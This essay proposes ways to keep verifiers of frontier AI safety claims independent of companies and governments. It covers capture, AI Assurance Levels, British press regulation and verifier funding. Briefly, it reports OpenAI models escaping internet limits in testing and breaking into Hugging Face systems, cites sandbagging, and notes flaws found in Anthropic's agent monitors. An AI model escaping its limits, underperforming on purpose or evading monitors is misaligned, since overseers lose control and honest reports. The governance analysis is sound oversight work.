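# How to design independent verifiers of AI safety claims that neither companies nor governments control

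## What a verifier of AI safety claims does and how it loses its independence

The companies that build the most capable AI models make public claims about how safe those models are. Some claims appear in safety frameworks, which set out a company's conditions for releasing a model, and others in system cards, which report the company's tests of a particular model. Outsiders can seldom check these claims because the company holds the evidence. A verifier is an outside body that gets enough access to check whether a claim is true and then reports what it found.

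Demand for verifiers grew quickly in 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outside evaluators nearly the same access as an employee. Legislators have also acted. California's SB 813, for example, lets an organisation apply to the state to be designated as a verifier. But readers have little reason to trust a verifier's report if the company or the government can decide what goes into it.

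### Who does the checking

Much of the vocabulary comes from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the terms, sorts checks by who performs them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines its own product, either directly or through a consultant who acts for it and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer group. The standard also counts regulators as second parties, because they enforce product law on users' behalf. A third-party check comes from someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

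By these definitions, an outside firm that tests a model under an AI company's direction is doing first-party work, however the company describes it publicly. A government laboratory is independent of the company, but governments regulate and buy AI, so many of their checks are second-party.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes verification from evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation measures or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it, and an evaluator can then compare the result with a standard. If a company truthfully reported that it ran a weak test, verification would confirm the report, but evaluation against a decent standard would find the testing inadequate. The paper uses "audit" to mean doing both with access to non-public information.

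Few bodies do this work in late 2026. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, tests models before release and has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. SecureBio looks for biological risks, and Transluce has published proposals for assessments inside companies. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception and loss of control, warned in May that outsiders may soon be unable to verify rigorous claims about loss of control without deeper access. Governments run two more, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. Brundage and colleagues report that both have found safety problems before a release and that developers then fixed them.

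### Three claims and the evidence they need

Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The strength of that claim depends on how hard someone has tried to get such help from the model. The verifier needs a version of the model without guardrails, because guardrails would hide what the model can do, and it needs time to try many ways of drawing the ability out. It also has to consider sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Companies do not publish versions without guardrails, and they withhold some of their analysis of how an attack might proceed. In biology, even the test questions and answer keys may be too dangerous to publish.

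To check a claim that a safeguard is in place, the verifier has to confirm that the tested system matches the deployed one, attack the safeguard as a determined adversary would, and test again after changes. A filter that blocks dangerous requests in the tested copy may run with looser settings in the product that customers use. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes, such as a new tool or a relaxed threshold, that alter the risk while the model itself stays the same. Publishing the details of a filter would help people defeat it.

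Most outside testing has gone through an API, the interface by which software sends requests to a model. Testers can't use an API to examine safeguards that operate only inside a company, such as the monitors that watch its own AI agents on its internal network. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee, given three weeks to attack some of Anthropic's monitors, found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

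The third kind of claim is that a company followed its own release rule. The evidence is mostly about what people did, and includes the release checklist, the record of the decision, the log of concerns that staff raised, and interviews about what happened in practice. The verifier should also repeat a sample of the tests behind the decision. Like most businesses, companies keep such records private, and some fear that an outsider will find improprieties that lead to lawsuits. A company can easily mislead with a true claim of this kind by following its rule for the flagship product while running a riskier model internally that no outsider has examined.

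Some of this secrecy has legitimate reasons. Privacy law limits who may see training data, export controls can bar foreign nationals from certain information, and a thief who obtained a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) could run it without any safeguards. For these reasons, publishing everything would be a poor substitute for a verifier, and readers of the verifier's report must trust someone whose evidence they cannot see. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each report at least state the version examined, the permitted uses and whatever the verifier left out. A finding about one version should not automatically be applied to the next.

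### Capture

Capture means that a verifier comes to serve the interests of those it checks, through money, access, careers or shared outlook. The idea comes from the study of government regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Because the state can tax, forbid and compel, firms have reason to seek its help in obtaining subsidies, keeping out new rivals, hampering substitute products and fixing prices. The public loses more than the industry gains, but voters cannot vote on every such measure.

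Stigler tested the argument on trucking. American states limited truck weights in the early 1930s, and railways wanted tight limits because trucks were taking their short-haul freight. Across 48 states, the limits for four-wheel trucks were looser where farms had many trucks, where roads were better, and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat. Together these factors accounted for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Such correlations can't show who lobbied whom, but the rules in Texas and Louisiana were clearly meant to protect railways. A truck serving two or more railway stations, and so competing with the railway, could carry 7,000 pounds, while a truck serving only one could carry 14,000.

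Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. According to ProMarket (2021), later theorists soon replaced the "strong form" of his claim with accounts in which several interests compete and negotiate. Theorists still expect that regulators will always listen to an industry, while any other interest must first organise itself to be heard. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists capture as more likely when innovation is rapid, industry knows much more than the regulator, and resources are concentrated, and all of these conditions apply to AI companies.

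A verifier can also lose its independence for reasons other than self-interest. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asked why regulators who took no bribes had so often sided with banks. He proposed that people trust those they see as part of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and adopt the views of people in their social networks. Laboratory evidence supports the first two mechanisms. Swiss officers in training trusted members of their own randomly formed platoons more than others, and players in a bargaining game offered more money to "stars", a label the experimenters had in effect assigned at random.

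Kwak recounts a visit that staff from the new US consumer protection bureau made to a large bank in 2010. An executive introduced himself to an employee of the bank's regulator, whom he mistook for one of the bureau's staff. The employee replied, "No, I'm one of you."

Beliefs have many causes, and Kwak conceded in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016) that the data to separate them hardly exist, so none of this proves that a shared outlook decided any particular policy. But the conditions he describes are easy to find in AI evaluation. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with company staff, and Kalkar and colleagues warn of a "monoculture" in how both groups think about risk. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI and now heads the auditing institute AVERI, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*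 (2026) notes. A verifier needs people with the knowledge gained in such jobs, but they are also the most likely to see a safety problem as the company does.

ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. A verifier that comes to share the outlook of those it checks can remain independent in this sense but lose its impartiality.

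### State control and the levers behind both dangers

State control is a government's power to decide what the verifier finds or publishes, or whether it survives. A government may want a national champion to look safe, or a company it dislikes to look dangerous. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a central regulator might also face pressure from lawyers, teachers, health providers or media companies, whose income AI threatens.

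Formal separation from the state does not guarantee independence. The Regulatory Review's *Searching for Real Regulatory Independence* (2016) argues that a regulator inside a ministry can be more independent than one in a separate body. The OECD identifies "pinch points" where independence is at risk, including finance, leadership, staff behaviour and the political cycle. For a verifier of AI claims, seven levers matter most, and both companies and governments can use all of them.

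| Lever | How a company could pull it | How a government could pull it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Pay the fees and choose who gets the next contract; supply free computing | Cut a grant or budget; favour compliant verifiers in public contracts |
| Appointments | Seek board seats; object to particular assessors | Appoint or dismiss directors; refuse security clearances |
| Access | Narrow or end access to models, staff and records; set very short deadlines | Guarantee access only to approved verifiers, then drop one from the list |
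| Information | Choose which documents to show; bury the verifier in complexity; redact reports | Classify findings; withhold intelligence about threats |
| Careers | Hire the verifier's staff, or let them expect it | Offer or deny public posts |
| Licences | Lobby for admission rules that suit friendly verifiers | Refuse, suspend or revoke a licence |
| Legal threats | Sue over confidentiality; close the accounts of researchers who probe a model | Investigate or prosecute; invoke secrecy or export law |

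Some threats to a verifier's independence are already documented. Before the financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision depended on fees from the institutions it supervised, and according to Kwak, it seems to have courted them by promising lax regulation. AI developers have reportedly limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded results on very short timelines. Researchers who probe models without an invitation risk losing access or facing legal threats.

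An evaluator who will need a company's permission again next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if the company never asks for that. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined this dependence in twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes, looking at who designed the tests and who controlled the computing, data, funding and model access. Evaluators who controlled only the design never reached more than partial independence. Kenya's institute, for example, built tasks on fraud and phishing for an exercise in 2025, but there is no record that it ran any of the models. The finding is partly a matter of definition, since the paper counts exposure to a supplier's displeasure as a loss of independence. It still shows that choosing the tests gives evaluators little independence when someone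 else can cut off the resources they need to run them.

### Why a cure for one danger can create the other

Most AI verifiers today have access because a company grants it, and the company can withdraw it. A law could require companies to give access to approved verifiers, but the official who approves them could then revoke the licence of a verifier whose findings embarrass the government. Similarly, replacing a company's fees with a public grant removes the company's financial influence over the verifier but gives that influence to whoever sets the budget. A verifier that refuses both the licence and the grant limits the government's influence, but it has no legal right of access or public funding to rely on if a company excludes it.

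Some safeguards avoid this trade-off. Disclosing conflicts of interest, publishing the terms of each contract and drawing income from several unrelated sources reduce the influence of both companies and governments over the verifier. But these are the milder measures, and none of them gets a verifier into a building if the owner refuses entry.

Brundage and colleagues propose that private bodies carry out audits while public authorities set minimum requirements, accredit auditors (confirm that they are competent and impartial) and punish negligence. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, and that private auditing stops any single institution from holding all the power over AI oversight. This seems right as far as it goes, but the public authority would still control who is licensed to audit.

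### How much confidence an audit can support

The same authors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much a reader must take on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor accepts most company statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor gathers direct evidence but assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. At AAL-3, the reader has to trust only that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. An AAL-4 audit should hold up against a well-funded company doing its best to cheat.

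| Level | Time and access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Independence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API tests and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
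| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to model internals, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Accreditation; waiting periods for staff who change sides; varied income; disclosed terms |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if records of computing use are good enough | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several accredited auditors; payment from someone other than the auditee; an oversight body that sees unredacted reports |
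| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several separately chosen teams; probably government involvement; perhaps security clearances and more than one country |

The level limits which claims a verifier can settle, and each higher level costs more. At AAL-1, an auditor can conclude, "We found no evidence of this ability in three weeks of testing." Confirming that a company followed its release rule takes AAL-2, because an AAL-1 auditor cannot tell whether the company's practice matches its paperwork. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the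 year. They thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

The scale is a proposal, and its co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who might carry out such audits. Real engagements do not always fit the scale. At Anthropic, METR had access to internal systems well beyond AAL-1, but the work lasted three weeks and involved one person.

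A larger gap is in the safeguards against government influence. The paper calls for auditors free from both political and commercial influence, but nearly all the safeguards it attaches to particular levels are meant to limit the company's influence through payment, past employment and shareholdings. At AAL-4, it says government involvement is probably necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. The level that best protects against a lying company therefore also gives a government the most influence over the verifier. The paper's only suggestion that would restrain any single government is to involve several countries.

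### Older systems that face a similar problem

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. It covers toys, lifts and medical devices, and often ends in a certificate, which ISO describes as written assurance from an independent body. It resembles AI verification because certifiers examine confidential designs and manufacturers commonly pay them. But AI auditors have no agreed criteria as detailed as the settled ones a lift inspector uses, and an AI product may change within weeks, while a lift stays as built.

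Fact-checker networks certify organisations that check public statements. The best known, the International Fact-Checking Network, has outside assessors judge each applicant against a shared code of principles. Like AI verifiers, its members rule on whether particular claims are true, and they face accusations of bias from those they rule against. But any number of fact-checkers can examine the same speech and expose one another's mistakes, while an AI verifier may be the only outsider who sees the evidence.

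Press councils hear complaints against newspapers and publish rulings under a code of conduct. Many exist because publishers and journalists wanted some accountability without giving ministers power over what newspapers print. That is close to the aim of an AI verifier that must answer to neither companies nor governments. A press council's task is easier in one respect, because the article in dispute is already public and the council can usually start work without asking the newspaper for access.

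## Choosing the verifier's legal relation to government, with lessons from press councils

The founders of a verifier must decide how far its existence will depend on the law. Press councils have tried most of the options since the 1950s, under very different governments. They have taken four legal forms, which differ in who can create the body, change its rules and close it.

| Legal form | Who creates the body | Who can change it | Who can abolish it | Press examples |
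|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely voluntary | Companies in the industry, or private founders | Its members or funders | Its members or funders, if they leave or stop paying | Britain's Press Complaints Commission and its successor, IPSO; the German Press Council, which also takes a state grant |
| Voluntary with legal incentives | Private founders; the legislature then rewards membership | The founders change the body; the legislature changes the reward | The founders; the state can only take away the reward | Press Council of Ireland |
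| Self-governing, recognised by an independent panel | Private founders create the body; the state creates the panel | The founders, as long as the body still meets the panel's criteria | The founders; the panel can withdraw recognition but cannot close the body | Impress, in Britain |
| Statutory | The legislature | The legislature, usually by simple majority | The legislature, usually by simple majority | Denmark, Sri Lanka |

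METR and most other outside evaluators of AI are purely voluntary bodies. Although no minister can dissolve them, companies can refuse them access. Britain is the most useful case to study because its newspapers used this form of oversight for two decades, it failed publicly, and Parliament then backed replacing it with a system in which a panel recognises press regulators.

### How the Press Complaints Commission failed

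British newspapers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991, after a government-appointed committee gave them a last chance to regulate themselves. Publishers paid for it and editors wrote its code. It could require a newspaper to print a critical ruling, but it could not impose fines or compel anyone to produce evidence.

In January 2007 a court jailed the royal editor of the *News of the World* and a private investigator for intercepting voicemail messages. Two years later the *Guardian* reported that the practice had been far more widespread. The PCC investigated and announced in November 2009 that it had seen no new evidence that the *News of the World* had misled it. The PCC had relied heavily on what that newspaper chose to tell it, much as an AAL-1 auditor relies on an AI company.

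The Press Recognition Panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025) describes what followed. In July 2011 it emerged that an investigator hired by the newspaper had intercepted the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl, which gave her parents false hope that she was alive. Within days the owner closed the newspaper and Prime Minister David Cameron announced a public inquiry under Lord Justice Leveson. The PCC withdrew its 2009 report. By then the publisher of the *Daily Express* had left the PCC and stopped paying, and the PCC had no way to make it return.

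### What Leveson proposed

The Leveson Inquiry, which reported on 29 November 2012, recommended that publishers create a new regulator for themselves. Its *Summary of Recommendations* called for a board chosen "without any influence from industry or Government". The regulator would investigate on its own initiative, offer cheap arbitration as an alternative to the courts, and fine a publisher up to 1% of turnover, capped at £1 million.

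He also proposed a second body to check the first. Inforrm (2012), a blog on media law, described this as an independent audit. The press would develop its own system, an outside body would verify that the system was independent and effective, and members would then get certain legal protections. The outside body would have no part in regulating newspapers.

Leveson thought a statute should set up the second body. Newspapers objected to any press law, and Cameron was reluctant to pass one, so the parties settled on a Royal Charter. A Royal Charter lets the monarch, on ministers' advice, create a corporate body without an Act of Parliament. The Media Standards Trust (2013), a charity that had wanted legislation, accepted that the charter was meant to reassure the newspapers.

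A charter is in one respect more exposed to ministers than a statute, because the Privy Council can usually amend it. Inforrm (2013) pointed out that the Privy Council is in practice a committee of ministers who meet in private. The drafters therefore required any change to the Charter to have the support of two-thirds of those voting in the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the Scottish Parliament. Shortly before the Charter was approved on 30 October 2013, the government added a requirement that the board of the recognition body agree unanimously to any change. *Government offers publishers final deal on Royal Charter* (Boyle, 2013) reported this as a concession to the newspapers.

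The lock gets its legal force from an ordinary Act, which a later Parliament could repeal by a simple majority. Ministers can no longer change the rules quietly, but a government with a majority could still change them openly.

### How the Press Recognition Panel works

The Charter created the Press Recognition Panel, which came into legal existence in November 2014. An independent committee appointed the chair and then chose the other five board members with the chair, according to the Panel's *Annual report and financial statements for the period ended 31 March 2015*, so neither ministers nor publishers picked any of the board.

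The Panel's main job is to decide whether a press regulator that applies to it meets 29 criteria. These cover independence, impartiality, finances, standards, transparency and the handling of complaints. For example, a recognised regulator must be able to decide how prominently a newspaper prints a correction, and it must have no power to stop anyone from publishing anything. The Panel does not hear complaints about newspapers itself.

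Impress, the only regulator the Panel has recognised, has been through three of these periodic reviews. For the latest, the Panel's staff wrote an assessment, and the board went through it criterion by criterion at a meeting in April 2025 and published its reasons. The Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025) lists the evidence: documents from Impress, public information, responses to an open call, and a sample of the cases Impress had handled. The Charter allows extra reviews only in exceptional circumstances, which makes it hard to order one in response to an unwelcome ruling.

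### Why Impress applied and IPSO refused

Jonathan Heawood founded Impress for small local, investigative and specialist publications. Recognition offered these publishers outside proof that an unknown regulator was independent, and a route to promised protection from legal costs, which can ruin a small title. They could not easily get either otherwise. The Panel recognised Impress on 25 October 2016. The News Media Association, the newspapers' trade body, asked the High Court to overturn the decision. In October 2017 the judges found all six of its main arguments unfounded. The association appealed, then dropped the appeal and paid the Panel's costs.

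Well before that, the large publishers had petitioned for a Royal Charter of their own design. A committee of the Privy Council declined to recommend it in October 2013, according to the UK Government's *Explanatory Note Final Draft Royal Charter 11 October 2013* (2013). In September 2014 the publishers launched the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) to replace the PCC. IPSO has never applied for recognition, because its members regard the Charter that governs recognition as a way for politicians to influence the press.

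The Panel thinks that IPSO's structure also prevents it from meeting the criteria, and that any reform would need the support of the Regulatory Funding Company, through which publishers fund IPSO. Publishers can therefore block the changes that would make IPSO independent of them.

### The costs incentive in section 40

Parliament expected resistance, and section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to overcome it by changing who pays for a lawsuit. In England the loser ordinarily pays most of the winner's costs. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* explains that under section 40, whoever won, a newspaper outside a recognised regulator would pay both sides' costs, while a person who sued a member newspaper instead of using the regulator's cheap arbitration would pay them. Courts could depart from these rules only in exceptional circumstances.

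Section 40 needed a minister to bring it into force, and no minister ever did. In November 2016 the government asked the public whether to go ahead, and national newspapers printed coupons for readers to cut out and send in support of repeal. In March 2018 the government said it intended to repeal the section. Parliament repealed it in the Media Act 2024, in the hurried last days before a general election and with the support of the Labour opposition, which had previously favoured section 40. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government defeated an amendment that would have kept the protection for publishers who joined a recognised regulator and dropped the penalty for those who did not.

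A milder incentive did take effect in November 2015, when section 34 of the same Act began allowing courts to award exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, against publishers outside a recognised regulator. It did not lead any national newspaper to join Impress.

The two-thirds lock protected the Charter throughout, but ministers could withhold the incentive without changing the Charter, by not bringing section 40 into force. A legislature that wants companies to use recognised verifiers should make the incentive start on a fixed date, so that a minister would need a vote to stop it. It should also choose a fairer incentive. Making a newspaper that wins a lawsuit pay the loser's costs looks unjust even to people with no sympathy for the newspaper, and it gave publishers their best argument.

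### The record in numbers

Impress regulates more than 200 titles but no national newspapers, according to Wikipedia's *IMPRESS*. IPSO covers well over a thousand titles, including most national newspapers. The *Guardian* and the *Financial Times* handle complaints in-house. The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO's complaints process* (2026) reports how IPSO handled complaints in the last three years.

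| Year | Complaints rejected or assessed | Investigated | Upheld at a hearing | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7,876 | 364 | 52 | 0.7% |
| 2024 | 6,524 | 307 | 43 | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 6,284 | 364 | 53 | 0.8% |

IPSO describes 2025 very differently. According to *IPSO Annual Report*, an article in the trade publication Journalism.co.uk, IPSO investigated 555 complaints and resolved more than two-thirds of them in the public's favour. The 555 include 191 cases in a category that IPSO had not counted in earlier years. The two-thirds figure covers only complaints that IPSO chose to investigate, and IPSO counts settlements with the newspaper as resolved in the public's favour. Upheld complaints and settlements together made up less than 4% of everything IPSO recorded.

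A low share of upheld complaints is weak evidence by itself, because many complaints to any regulator are trivial, duplicated or outside its rules. In a March 2026 speech reported by Shipton in *Pushback as Culture Secretary criticises press regulator*, Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy asked whether the figure meant that everything in the British press was accurate or that the system needed to be more robust.

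In twelve years, IPSO has never imposed a fine or opened a standards investigation, its procedure for serious failings at a publisher. The threshold for an investigation is high, since breaches must be both serious and systemic, but *Untrusted and unaccountable* (Sparkes and Chivers, 2026) argues that some publishers have clearly met it and that IPSO still did not investigate them. Sparkes and Chivers both campaign against IPSO, and its supporters can answer that informal pressure works. For example, the *Jewish Chronicle* removed a freelance journalist's articles on the war in Gaza and apologised after concerns about them. IPSO worked with the newspaper in 2025 and was satisfied with its response, as Press Gazette's *Telegraph recorded most Editors’ Code breaches in 2025* reports. That may well have been the right outcome in that case, but it is hard to believe that it was right every time,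 across most of the national press, for twelve years.

The Panel is not neutral here, because IPSO is the largest body to have refused its recognition. IPSO complained in its *Response to Press Recognition Panel’s annual report* (2021) that the Panel repeated other people's criticisms without testing them. IPSO's chair, Lord Faulks, maintains in *10 years of regulated journalism* that IPSO has met the challenge Leveson set. But the counts of investigations and fines do not depend on the Panel's opinion.

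The recognised regulator therefore has good evidence of its independence but little reach, while the regulator with wider reach has never used its strongest powers. In October the Press Recognition Panel asked again, in *PRP launches Call for Information on the effectiveness and independence of press* (2026), what would persuade more publishers to take part. It had suggested an answer in June, when the government was consulting on how to make trustworthy news easier to find online. In *PRP statement on the Government’s Media Green Paper* (2026), the Panel argued that prominence and legal privileges should go to publishers with a recognised regulator. The News Media Association is lobbying against the prominence plans, according to Petley in *Questions of Trust*, published by the campaign group Hacked Off.

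### Whether recognition is licensing by another name

England stopped licensing printers in 1695, and British newspapers have long been determined to prevent its return. Their case against recognition is that politicians agreed the criteria, a body created by politicians decides who meets them, and the law then punishes those who stay outside. A publisher whose regulator lost recognition could face crippling costs even though nobody had censored an article, and a later government might rewrite the criteria. Even neutral reporting made the comparison with licensing. Ponsford (2013), in *Government gives ground on arbitration and Editors’ Code*, described the planned Panel as a body to "license" regulators. The language has since grown harsher, and Dinnage (2026), in *Why Hugh Grant is the last person Burnham should listen to*, calls Grant's campaign for press reform an attempt to censor newspapers.

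Supporters reply that the Panel does not license the press, because nobody in Britain needs its permission to publish. The Panel assesses regulators rather than articles, recognised regulators cannot block publication, and the lock stops ministers from changing the criteria on their own.

The evidence so far favours the supporters on interference with journalism, though it is weaker than it looks. Nothing in the Panel's record suggests that a minister has used it to influence a story, but the Panel has never overseen the regulator of a national newspaper, and ministers have less reason to pressure a small local title.

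The newspapers had reason to question whether the scheme was really voluntary. Publishers could refuse recognition, but section 40 would have made refusal very expensive. Politicians also interfered with the system, though in the newspapers' favour, when they withheld this incentive after Parliament had passed it.

IPSO stayed outside the Charter but still came under government pressure. Erdos (2026) recounts in *Lost in Inaction* that IPSO announced a "compulsory" arbitration scheme after the government pressed for one. Ministers who can threaten to legislate have influence over a purely voluntary body, and no formal rule limits how they use that influence.

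The free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19 raised a more careful objection in *UK*, its analysis of the draft Charter. It wanted the Charter to guarantee the Panel's autonomy and forbid political or economic interference. It also thought the Charter went into too much detail about how a press regulator should be organised. Each extra criterion gives more influence to whoever writes the criteria, but a short list of vague principles gives more discretion to whoever applies them. For a body that recognises AI verifiers, a small number of precise tests seems the best compromise.

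### Ireland, Denmark, Germany and Sri Lanka

Irish newspapers set up their own press council in 2007, after a government advisory group had recommended a statutory one. The Defamation Act 2009 then allowed the justice minister, with the approval of both houses of parliament, to recognise a single body as the Press Council. That body had to meet minimum requirements, such as having seven of its thirteen directors represent the public interest. In return, when a newspaper defended a defamation claim by arguing that it had published fairly and reasonably, the court could consider whether it followed the council's code. A publisher outside the council could still use that defence by showing that it kept to equivalent standards.

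The Irish editions of several British newspapers joined the Irish press council, although their parent companies refuse recognition in Britain. The Irish scheme formally gives a minister more power than the British one, since the minister can also revoke recognition. The publishers seem to have objected more to the penalty than to the minister's role. It probably also helped that they had designed the council themselves before the law recognised it, but one country's experience is not enough to show how much each factor mattered.

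Denmark's press council is statutory. Under the Media Liability Act of 1991, the justice minister appoints its eight members from nominations made by others. The president of the Supreme Court nominates the chair and deputy chair, the journalists' union and media managers nominate four members, and an adult-education organisation nominates two to represent the public. The council covers print newspapers automatically. It can order them to publish its criticism but cannot fine them for breaking press ethics. An editor who ignores an order to publish commits an offence.

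German publishers and journalists founded their press council in 1956 to head off a federal press law. The state has no say over its members. Under a 1976 law, the federal government pays a grant towards the council's complaints work, with the stated aim of securing its independence. The council's strongest sanction is a public reprimand. In the early 1980s, publishers, rather than the government that helped fund the council, halted its work for several years by refusing to print reprimands. It resumed only when they promised to print them.

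Sri Lanka's press council, like Denmark's, is statutory. Under a 1973 law, the president appoints six of its seven members, and the seventh is the government's director of information. Journalists can also be imprisoned under the law for publishing certain matters, including Cabinet proceedings. The council fell dormant in the early 2000s, and newspapers set up their own complaints body. In 2009, after the civil war, the government revived the statutory council, and organisations of journalists, editors and publishers accused the government of trying to control the press.

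The Danish and Sri Lankan councils are both established by Act of parliament, so the statute alone cannot explain why only one of them drew that accusation. The two countries' politics differed greatly, but so did their appointment rules. The Danish minister must choose from names that courts and professional bodies put forward, while the Sri Lankan president chooses freely. Anyone reviewing a proposed law on AI verifiers should look at the nomination rules before worrying about whether the verifier is statutory.

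### A recogniser for AI verifiers

The British design could be adapted to AI by having private founders set up verifiers and a separate panel decide whether each applicant is independent. Neither ministers nor AI companies would choose the panel's board. The panel would publish its reasons and reassess each verifier every few years. Because it would never rule on whether a model is safe or whether a verifier's report was right, a government that disliked a report would gain little by influencing the panel.

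That boundary needs precise wording, since a question about independence can easily turn into a question about findings.

| The recogniser may ask | The recogniser may not ask |
|---|---|
| Who can appoint and dismiss the directors? | Are the directors too harsh on a company? |
| Did the company see the draft, and did the verifier log every change it then made? | Were the changes correct? |
| Did anyone on the team own shares in the company or expect a job there? | Did the team choose good tests? |
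| Could one funder's departure close the verifier? | Was the last report worth the money? |

The Press Recognition Panel samples Impress's case files, and a similar panel for AI would want to sample a verifier's files. Those files may contain details of a model's dangerous abilities, and if the panel's staff needed security clearance to read them, the government could influence the panel by refusing clearance. The panel could avoid most of this risk by examining only contracts, minutes, conflict declarations and the log of changes to each draft, and not the technical evidence.

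A completely independent verifier may still be bad at testing models, and an independence test would not detect this. Accreditation bodies should check competence, and they need technical experts of their own to do it.

No legal device will protect the recogniser completely. Most legislatures cannot bind their successors. A country without royal charters would have to rely on a statute, or on a foundation whose deed ministers cannot alter. Several governments could also create the recogniser jointly, so that each has less power to change it.

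The larger danger is that the important companies never sign up, as happened in Britain. Recognition therefore has to bring AI companies something they want. A government could accept safety reports from companies bidding for its contracts only if a recognised verifier had written them. Ireland's experience suggests starting with such a reward and letting the industry help design the scheme. But the industry should not control the verifier's rules the way publishers still control IPSO's.

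### Where press councils stop being a guide

If Impress or IPSO misjudges a complaint, anyone can compare the ruling with the published article and point out the error. An AI verifier's evidence stays inside the company, so poor verification might go unnoticed for years. Recognition of independence is therefore worth less for AI verifiers than for press regulators, unless someone else with access repeats a sample of the verifier's checks.

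The need for access also weakens the voluntary forms, because a verifier that a company shuts out has almost nothing to report beyond the refusal. Some legal duty to admit verifiers is probably necessary, but it would involve the state, which the recognition model tries to keep at a distance. The law can limit the state's role by placing the duty on the company and not regulating the verifier's constitution. If a later government repealed the duty, the verifier would lose access but would still exist, and it could publish what it already knew. Some recent laws give the state a larger role by letting it designate AI auditors.

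In press regulation, newspapers most need protection from the state because they criticise ministers. An AI company has a much weaker claim than a newspaper to be free of licensing, which governments already impose on banks, airlines and drug manufacturers. The verifier's claim is closer to the newspaper's, because it publishes findings that may embarrass a government as well as a company. A law can require AI companies to undergo checks without threatening anyone's freedom to publish, provided it does not let a minister silence the verifier.

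The number of companies in the industry also matters. Britain has many hundreds of publishers, so Impress could survive on small ones after the national newspapers refused to join. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. If they all refused, a recognised verifier could still examine smaller developers, but it would have no access to the models that prompted the demand for verification.

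## Deciding who pays the verifier

Whoever pays a verifier can usually stop paying, which gives them influence over it. British publishers keep much of their influence over IPSO, the press regulator, by controlling the company that funds it, and an AI verifier could lose its independence in the same way. There are six plausible payers, and each gives the verifier someone different to please.

| Payer | Whom the verifier must please | How the money can stop |
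|---|---|---|
| The auditee | The managers who choose the next verifier | The company hires someone else or withholds the fee |
| Industry levy or pooled fund | Whoever runs the fund | A legislature cuts the levy; a company leaves a voluntary fund |
| Philanthropy | A few grant-makers and the donors behind them | A grant ends and nobody renews it |
| Government | Ministers, officials and the legislators who vote the budget | A budget cut, or a contract that goes elsewhere |
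| Insurers | The underwriters who decide which risks to cover | Insurers exclude AI from their policies |
| Customers | Large buyers of AI services | Buyers cancel, or wait for someone else to pay |

### When a false pass pays

A false pass is a favourable report that the evidence does not justify. A verifier that cared only about money would gain from giving one when

B > p × F

A verifier gains by issuing a false pass when the profit on the business it would lose by reporting honestly (B) is greater than the penalty for being caught (F) multiplied by the chance of being caught (p). The penalty includes fines, lost clients and perhaps a lost licence.

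Suppose a verifier makes $400,000 a year from one AI company and expects the work to last five more years, so B is $2 million. If one false pass in twenty is discovered, and discovery would cost the verifier $10 million, the expected penalty is 5% of $10 million, or $500,000. The verifier can therefore expect to gain $1.5 million by cheating.

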